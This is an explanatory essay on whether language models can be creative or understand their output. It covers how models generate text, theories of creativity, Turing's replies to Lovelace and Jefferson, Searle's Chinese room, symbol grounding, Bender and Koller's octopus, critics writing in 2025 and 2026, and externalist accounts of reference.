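# Creativity and understanding in language models, and the argument from physical determinism

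## The question and the terms it turns on

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. People use these models to write poems, stories, computer programs and mathematical proofs. Many hold that a model's poem is empty, however well it reads, and isn't creative in the way a person's poem is, because the model didn't understand what it wrote. Others answer that a brain is a machine too, so being a machine doesn't by itself rule out understanding or creativity.

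The dispute is older than language models. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden gives the popular version of each side, that computers are "basically just tin-cans" and that the human mind "doesn't do it by magic". She uses the second remark to argue only that a computer could in principle produce work that looks creative. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) treats whether the computer would "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer.

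Institutions have also taken sides. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) found that in April 2026 the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both had policies describing these systems as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this builds a strong claim about the mind into a rule for authors, and would prefer rules based on how reliably a system performs particular tasks.

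In everyday discussion, people conflate four questions. Is the output creative? Does the model understand it? Does creating something require understanding it? And does it matter to any of these questions that both the model's output and a human poet's thoughts have physical causes?

Someone who calls the poem empty relies on two claims, that the model does not understand the poem and that nothing can create without understanding. The argument fails if either is false. A reader could agree that the model understands nothing and still call the poem creative, because they judge creativity only by how new and how good the poem is. A reader who thinks the model does understand the poem could still find it stale. The remark about brains only removes one reason for denying that the model understands, namely that the model is a physical mechanism, and a sceptic may well have others.

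Researchers who study the same systems reach opposite verdicts partly because they answer different questions on this list. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, divide the debate by whether people judge the finished work or the process and the maker behind it. They think current systems produce creative work, though not of the highest kind, but lack much of what goes into a creative process.

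### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

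Longer texts come from repeating this one step. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities come from training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network text from websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a request for a couplet, it may write a second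 request instead of the couplet.

In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it further on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a good score. The score can also depend on whether an answer is correct. Developers train "reasoning" models to write out working before they reply. Lin stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model.

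Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the popular argument that a language model cannot be doing anything as sophisticated as reasoning because it only predicts the next token. The argument fails because later training rewards things other than accurate prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does. Their objection shows only that being trained to predict does not by itself show that a model is incapable of understanding, and studies of trained models are still needed to find out what they can do.

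The probabilities still do not settle which word appears on the page. A separate procedure chooses, and its best-known setting is the temperature. The network first gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software converts scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "The lamp burned low, the house was still, / And frost lay white along the" and needs a last word. The only candidates are "sill", "hill" and "road", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 (invented for the example). At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so roughly one couplet in eleven fails to rhyme. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12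 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks "sill". Raising it to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

Any couplet a reader sees is therefore one sample from a much larger range. Lin uses this difference between what a model has learned and what it happens to produce to answer the charge that models can only write "the average of the internet". On this account, bland output usually results from product choices, such as a low temperature, training that favours generic phrasing, and the same standing instructions for everyone. But raising the temperature is a poor way to make a model more creative, because in the example it makes both the less obvious rhyme and the failed rhyme more likely.

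When a model works as an agent, software calls it repeatedly. In the loop Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, each call supplies the user's request, the latest result from the outside world and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and a piece of code, the program runs the code, and the result goes into the next call. The last output, which contains no code to run, is the answer. The network does the same thing on each call, but the whole system may be able to do much more than a single call can. Lin cites GeneGPT, an early system that let a model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In the everyday dispute, "the model" can therefore mean either the network alone or the network with its tools and memory, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

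### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, by which a thing is creative if it is both new and valuable (some say "effective" or "useful"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that scholars often credit the idea to Kant, who remarked that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters may be new, but it isn't creative under this definition because it has no value.

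Philosophers have questioned the part of the definition that requires creative things to be valuable. An ingenious instrument of torture seems creative but is not good. Berys Gaut therefore requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, while Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value requirement altogether.

Under the standard definition, whether a poem is creative depends only on its novelty and value, so a model with no understanding could write a creative poem. Several philosophers find this definition too broad and add a condition on how the work came about, such as that it isn't a copy, that its maker didn't fully foresee it, or that it came from an agent (in some versions, one who intended to make it).

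Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the person who has it, and historically novel if nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl but not historically novel, because Shakespeare had it first. Boden would give her full credit unless an adult had been supplying her with the parts of the idea. The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model. A model trained on *Macbeth* is not in the girl's position, even if it never repeats the line word for word. And because the training text contains trillions of words, it is often hard to establish what was new to the model.

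Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a creative idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within the rules of an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens was exploring the space of English grammar when he put seven adjectives in front of "sinner" to describe Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas impossible under the old rules become possible. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until Kekulé proposed that benzene is a closed ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry. Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to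 judge whether the change was deep.

In 2009 Boden thought combination the hardest of the three for a computer. An image has to be apt as well as new, and judging aptness takes a huge stock of everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. One of the best examples she could offer was JAPE, a program that made punning riddles ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer"). Language models learn from texts that contain much of that knowledge, so they at least have far more to combine.

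### Aboutness and determinism

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will freeze tonight is about the weather, and so is the sentence that expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the term with "intention", meaning a purpose, since intentions are only one of many mental states that have intentionality, alongside beliefs, hopes and fears.

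A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right. Thoughts are the usual example. A thing has derived intentionality if it is about something because the people who made or use it gave it that meaning. The ink on a shopping list has only derived intentionality. The couplet above has at least derived intentionality, since English speakers have long used the word "frost" for frost. People dispute whether anything inside the model is about frost in its own right.

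Determinism is a thesis about the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, it is true if how things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens afterward. Writers on free will usually define it as the thesis that a complete statement of the facts at one time and of the laws logically entails every truth about what happens later. *What is Determinism* rejects that definition and argues for one that explicitly mentions natural necessity.

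Determinism differs from predictability, though people often confuse the two. A chaotic system can obey strict laws and still be impossible for any forecaster in the same world to predict. Determinism also differs from fatalism, which holds that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Under determinism, what people do is among the causes of what happens next.

There is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out. Small exceptions might not matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world whose laws fix everything except that, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence somewhere in a vast region of space. Determinism would be false there, but worries about human freedom would be unchanged. The random draw in a language model's sampling doesn't count against determinism either, because computers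 normally get their random numbers from a program that follows fixed rules.

### What "understanding" could mean

No definition of "understanding" is as widely accepted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a person who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Language models can infer that this person may not think highly of the colleague. Researchers disagree about whether a system that draws this inference understands what it has read, partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

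On ability-based accounts, to understand something is to perform well on tasks that involve it. Model-based accounts require a suitable internal representation of the subject. Keller and Eisenmann, who take this distinction from work by Chen, Grimm, Russakovsky and Lombrozo, point out that a machine could pass the ability-based test and still fail the model-based one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines the network's internal workings and proposes three grades of understanding: forming a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a compact principle that replaces many memorised facts.

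Philosophers who study knowledge tend to say that understanding is a grasp of connections, above all of what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a rusting metal bar. To understand why it rusts is to see how the rust depends on the moisture in the air and on what the bar is made of. Another proposed criterion for understanding is grounding, the requirement that words connect at some point with things outside language, through perception or action.

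Some people reserve the word "understanding" for something that an embodied creature experiences. Lin separates this from functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and credits current models with only the functional kind. The experience should be more than a feeling of having understood, since conspiracy theorists often have that feeling too. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

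*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that, even with so many candidate meanings, we can't just drop the word "understanding" and report what each model can do. A doctor who gets an intriguing diagnosis from a model needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is parroting medical language. She could not tell which from a complete mathematical description of the network's computation alone. If she gave up the word "understanding", she would need another word for the same difference.

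## The case that language models write without understanding

Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known early version of the sceptic's case in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She had mathematics in mind and wanted to discourage exaggerated hopes. The engine could work through an analysis that someone had set out for it, but it could not anticipate a mathematical truth. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes a similar complaint that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made in 1887. He wrote that reasoning machines have no originality or initiative, and that such a machine "cannot find its own problems".

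Lovelace and Peirce were writing about originality. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, also required feeling and self-knowledge. In *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949) would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and "know that it had written it". His test depends on what caused the sonnet, so a machine could not pass it just by writing a good one.

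Jefferson thought that behaviour like ours depended on the body, and on hormones in particular. The scientist Grey Walter was building mechanical tortoises at the time. According to Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Jefferson thought a good demonstrator might persuade onlookers that one was real, but that another tortoise would find it "a disappointing mate".

### Turing's replies

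The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered both objections in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. His answers to Lovelace vary in quality. He says that she had never seen a machine that learned, so her remark was reasonable given her evidence but did not prove anything about machines in general. He asks who can be certain that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. He also reports that machines often surprise him, usually because he has been careless in working out what they will do.

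Surprise is weak evidence of creativity. A pocket calculator surprises anyone who has made a mistake in their own arithmetic, but nobody thinks the calculator is creative. Turing did not expect his appeal to surprise to silence his critics.

Turing's remarks on learning are a much stronger reply to Lovelace's objection. He says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, so it would be strange to say that the machine can do only what its teacher knows how to order. This fits language models well, since no engineer could write out the steps by which a model comes to end a couplet on "sill". A critic can still claim that anything new in the couplet came from the poets in the training text. Even if the model did originate the line, it might not understand it.

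Jefferson's objection was harder to answer. Turing replied that, taken strictly, it meant that one could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine. By the same standard, no one could be sure that anyone else thinks, so people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing assumed that Jefferson would sooner accept a test by conversation, and he sketched an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The witness agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

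An examination like this is a good way to catch a pupil who has learnt something "parrot fashion", in Turing's phrase. Current language models answer such questions easily, but an examiner would need a new poem, because Turing's dialogue is almost certainly in the training text. Gonçalves also quotes Turing's warning, from around 1951, that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form chosen beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating". A critic could accuse developers who train models on sample conversations of this.

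The larger problem is that a witness could pass without having felt anything, and Jefferson had asked for feeling. People who don't accept conversation as evidence of feeling can still believe that their neighbours feel things, because they have other reasons to, such as that their neighbours have the same kind of body. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gives this similarity as part of the reason people credit apes and dogs with mental states.

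Turing's critics made language the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that Turing had been happy with chess until Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules could be specified. Jefferson cited Descartes's remark that a parrot never uses words to express its own thoughts. Gonçalves notes that in 1948 Turing had called language the most impressive field to attempt but set it aside because learning it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

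### Searle's Chinese room

By the late 1970s, programs could answer questions about very short stories. One, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, used stored information about restaurants. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story never said so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, and Searle set out to refute them.

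He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He becomes so good at this, and the rules are so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument can then be put in four steps:

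1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program is not, by itself, enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the program, so Searle draws the same conclusion about every program and every language. He says the symbols a computer manipulates have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that the computer follows rules about their shapes, but the symbols don't refer to anything. On his view, the output has only derived intentionality, which is meaning that comes from the people who program and use the computer.

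Searle's target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, not the material it is made of. Asked whether a machine could think, he answers "obviously, yes", because people are such machines. The objection that brains are machines too therefore doesn't refute him. He holds that brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program.

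A language model multiplies and adds numbers, using weights it acquired in training, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote about restaurants. But Searle could do that with pencil and paper too, if he had the time, so his argument applies to this calculation as much as to Schank's rules. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one a second. That figure is a reason to distrust the imagination here. Picturing a man shuffling cards makes it seem obvious that there is no understanding in the room, but the picture leaves out nearly everything that happens when a model writes a sentence.

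Many critics gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They said that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle argues, and neither would the system, because every part of it would be inside him.

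This answer overlooks that what is true of the man may not be true of the process he is carrying out. Suppose that he memorised a chess program instead, written as rules for changing long strings of digits. He could beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing a game. He would have no idea what a bishop was, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing in the situation was keeping track of the bishops.

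Searle considers a version of this in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This assumes the point in dispute, and he gives no separate argument for it. He makes a stronger point when he asks what reason anyone has, apart from the good answers, to think that the Chinese subsystem understands anything. If good answers were enough, there would have been no need to talk about systems at all. So the systems reply shows that "nothing there understands" doesn't follow from "the man does not understand", but it doesn't show that the system understands. To show that, its defenders need evidence about how the system arrives at its answers.

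According to the robot reply, the computer in the story fails to understand because it is shut off from the world, and it would understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs that could walk about and hammer nails. Searle first remarks that anyone who says this has given up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

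The man's ignorance proves less here than in the original story. Proponents of the robot reply say that a symbol gets its meaning from its connection with hammers and nails outside, and that connection exists whether or not the man knows about it. To reject this reply, Searle again has to assume that the robot understands nothing the man doesn't. The two replies are stronger together, because the systems reply explains why the man's ignorance might not matter and the robot reply suggests where the meaning might come from.

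Searle grants that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, people would rationally credit it with mental states, "pending some reason not to". He thinks learning that a formal program produced all the behaviour would be such a reason, but someone who doesn't already accept his conclusion about programs need not agree.

### Learning from words alone

In his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, whose definitions lead to others, and the search never arrives at what anything means. An adult might still manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, by matching the patterns against a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks that someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language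 this way could never begin.

Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a small stock of basic words must be tied directly to perception through a learned ability to pick out the things they name. Other words can then get their meaning from these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and will then recognise one on sight. Harnad saw neural networks as a promising way to learn the features that distinguish one category from another. His argument is therefore much more favourable to machine understanding than Searle's.

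Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, directed the worry at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, so the relation consists of pairs $(e, i)$. Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ paired with it. When someone in a draughty room says "it's cold in here", $e$ is the sentence and $i$ may be to get somebody to shut the window. Text supplies only the expression in each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds themselves) has no way to learn meaning.

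In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies with generic praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. Bender and Koller say the octopus would be no help. GPT-2, a language model of the time, also produced nothing useful when they gave it a similar plea.

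The octopus thought experiment was a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to do. A current model will answer the question about the bear sensibly, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller also have an argument that doesn't depend on the forecast. They hold that when the octopus's replies seem to make sense, it is because A is making sense of them.

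Text may also contain more evidence of intent than they suggest. People's intentions affect what they write and how others reply. If "it's cold in here" is often followed by an apology and a mention of the window, the text contains evidence that the remark is a request to close it. A system that inferred the request from that evidence would have learned something about intent from form. Whether it would then know what cold is is a separate question. On some theories of meaning, a model's words can refer to things in the world even if the model has had no contact with them.

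The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It describes language models as systems that stitch together sequences of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other topics, such as the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in their training text. Jefferson had already borrowed the parrot from Descartes, and *Can machines think*, an early reply to Turing, argued that a machine that typed "I feel toothache" would deserve no more credit than a parrot or a gramophone record. The phrase gave sceptics a memorable name for their conclusion but added no argument to the octopus thought experiment.

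### Two premises, and what newer training does to them

Searle and Harnad rely on different premises, although people often cite them together. Searle has to assume that form cannot yield meaning, however the system is connected to the world. Harnad assumes only that a link to the world is missing, and he thinks engineers could supply one. They therefore disagree about the robot. Searle later restated his argument without the room, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as his "Derivation from Axioms". He argues that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form is not enough for content, so programs are not enough for minds. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the third premise, which the room is meant to make believable.

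The octopus thought experiment is harder to classify. Bender and Koller state their conclusion in terms of form, but the story persuades largely because the octopus has never seen a coconut. Readers can test which premise persuades them by imagining that the octopus has a camera on each island. If the octopus now seems able to learn what "coconut" means, they were persuaded by the missing connection between words and things. If it still seems only to match one stream of signals with another, they agree with Searle and ought to reject Harnad's remedy as well.

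Something like this has happened to language models. Developers now train many of them on images as well as text. The network turns patches of a picture into vectors of the kind it uses for words, and training adjusts the weights so that a photograph of a frosted window makes the word "frost" more likely. This is a crude version of the ability Harnad asked for, to pick out the things that words refer to. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that image recognition systems "appear to possess some understanding" of objects and scenes. Still, a model can't feel the cold of frost from a photograph, and someone else chose what to photograph.

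People's rankings of answers show which of two replies a person wanted. This is evidence about intent, which Bender and Koller said was absent from text. They limited their claim to systems trained only on form, and allowed that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data in which people had marked how one piece of text relates to another.

The results of actions can link a model's words to things even more closely. If reinforcement learning rewards a model when the program it wrote runs correctly, the way the model uses the word "sort" depends partly on whether real lists came out sorted. For computer code, this link is about as close as it could be, because the thing the words describe can be run. Turing anticipated part of this when he suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and then teaching it English by pointing things out and naming them. But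 he doubted that eyes and legs were essential, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some way to communicate in both directions. Keller learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand, though, so her example also suggests that sensory contact with things matters.

So the leading models now have some link to things beyond text. A sceptic can still say that the link is strong for some subjects, such as sorting a list, and very weak for others, such as frost or grief. None of this affects Searle's premise, because pixels, rankings and test results all reach the network as numbers, and someone could pass the same numbers to the man in the room.

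### Sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Tyler Austin Harper made a blunt version of this case in The Atlantic's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (2025). He wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, because they produce text by making statistical guesses about the next word. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* named Harper's article its worst take of the week and advised him to download Claude Code, a programming agent.

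The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more careful case in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. Chiang (2026) describes language models as "intrinsically ungrounded from reality", though his argument is mainly about consciousness. He allows that models might be useful and might change how people work in some fields, but he denies that a conscious being is using the words.

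Chiang begins with a prompt for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. The model writes a coherent dialogue, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. Chiang then changes the characters to a helpful chatbot and a user, and lets a real person type the user's lines. He argues that the chatbot is exactly as fictional as the Caesar in the dialogue. He compares the exchange to the old game of writing a sentence by repeatedly picking the middle word that a phone suggests.

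This argument gives good reason not to believe the chatbot character's descriptions of its feelings, but much less reason to think that nothing understood the dialogue. Caesar in a novel is fictional too, and the novelist understands every line Caesar speaks. Chiang would need a separate argument that the model, unlike the novelist, doesn't understand the lines it writes.

Chiang writes that no detail in a video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri could convince him it was real, because nobody has yet landed on Mars. He applies the same reasoning to conversation with a machine, since a plausible conversation is far easier to produce than a conscious speaker. Before taking such a conversation seriously, he would want to see a program with a body and sense organs that could survive as well as a lizard does. He would then look for a mouse's ability to deal with new situations, the social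 life of wolves and the toolmaking of chimpanzees. He would expect people to begin teaching it to communicate only after that, perhaps with a board of buttons.

The comparison to a video of a starship has some force for consciousness. A model is trained on many descriptions of feelings, so it would describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. The comparison works less well for understanding in the sense of ability, because a proof written by a model is a real proof that anyone can check, not just a depiction of one. *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness* makes a related point against Chiang's earlier comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG, a compressed copy of the web. It argues that nobody who relied on that comparison would have expected reasoning models or new mathematical proofs.

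Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, suggested that its model Claude might tell a grieving pet owner that it has no personal experiences but does understand. Chiang calls this dishonest. He argues that a search engine would lead the same person to posts by people who have lost dogs, and nobody would say that the search engine understands the loss. He is right about Claude if understanding grief requires having grieved. But a counsellor who has never owned a dog may understand a lot about how grief goes and what makes it worse, and a search engine does not use that knowledge to help the person asking.

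Chiang's reasons are close to Jefferson's. He writes that desperation is inseparable from stress hormones flooding the body, and that without a body a program could have no desires or emotions. Yet he accepts that the body might be virtual. Searle would disagree, because he would regard a simulated body as more symbols. Accepting a virtual body is also in tension with Chiang's point about hormones, since a virtual body would have only simulated ones. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) ties consciousness more closely to biology and thinks it more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

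In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, the critic Adam Kirsch (2026) applies the case to creative writing. He says AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see", and cannot do so even on request. All writers depend on how other people have used the language, he says, but people can also find new ways to use it because they can draw on their experience of reality, which is more fundamental than language. This is the same missing link that Harnad describes, and Kirsch uses it to explain why a model's poem would be stale.

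The explanation is plausible, but it should specify which experiences a writer needs. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, and he relied heavily on what others had written and told him about the Civil War. But he had been cold and frightened, and a sceptic will say that reading could not have given him those experiences.

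## The case that a language model's words and internal states have meaning

Most sceptics think meaning depends on something in the speaker. For Bender and Koller it is an intention to communicate, for Harnad a learned ability to recognise what a word names, and for Kirsch experience of reality. Since the 1970s many philosophers of language have thought that meaning depends partly on something outside the speaker. People talk successfully about things they have never seen and know almost nothing about, so something other than experience or knowledge must connect their words to those things. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

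Meaning can belong to a model's words or to the internal states that produce them. A photocopy of a poem about frost is about frost, although nothing inside the copier is. Showing that a model's couplet refers to frost therefore does not answer the objection that the model has no idea what frost is.

### Words that inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two sentences that turn up at a picnic. Ants wandering through the sand happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

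Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference. All he has ever read about Peano is a one-sentence article, which was wrong. He could describe Peano only as the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and that person was Gödel. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits that description, the message would be true. The message is false, so "Peano" must refer to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They take it from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody names a thing and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke joined a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

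Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet exactly like this one except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been naming. Putnam also noticed that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who calls an elm a beech is still wrong.

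A language model might inherit reference in the same way. The people who wrote "Peano" in its training text were talking about Peano, though Bender and Koller treated that text as form alone. If training makes the model part of the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that people should be arguing about whether a model is part of that community, rather than whether it has ever seen or touched anything. They don't claim to have shown that it is.

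The last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to type sensible messages, most people would accept that he could talk about Peano. This is a good argument against requiring sensory contact. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether something that also lacked wants and intentions could talk about Peano.

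### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but holds that intentions help to determine reference and that models can't plausibly have the right ones. The paper has to explain why the outputs still seem meaningful and how readers can learn true things from them.

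Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention needed may be very slight. At most, a speaker must intend to use the word as the community does, perhaps without ever thinking about it. Small children manage this. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They leave open whether a language model has the intention needed.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states but argues that their words still refer. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. According to Koch, this requirement rules out cases where someone hears a name and gives it to something else, such as a pet aardvark. Even people need the intention only when they first learn the name. Afterwards they say "Obama" automatically, and the name keeps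 its reference unless they decide to use it for something else. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to use words as its training text uses them.

The philosopher Mitchell Green objected that models use words very differently from people. For example, a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that a person who somehow couldn't apologise or give warnings could still use a name. Green's examples concern what else a speaker can do with language, while Kripke's theory requires very little of someone who borrows a name.

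There are other ways to deal with the missing intention. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, finds it in the people who design the models. Jessica Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), argues that reference doesn't require intention. According to Millière and Buckner, she uses children's speech and cases of involuntary reference to argue that mechanical repetition can pass a name on. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp concedes that a model's output gets its meaning only from the language, while human speech also gets meaning from what the speaker believes and intends.

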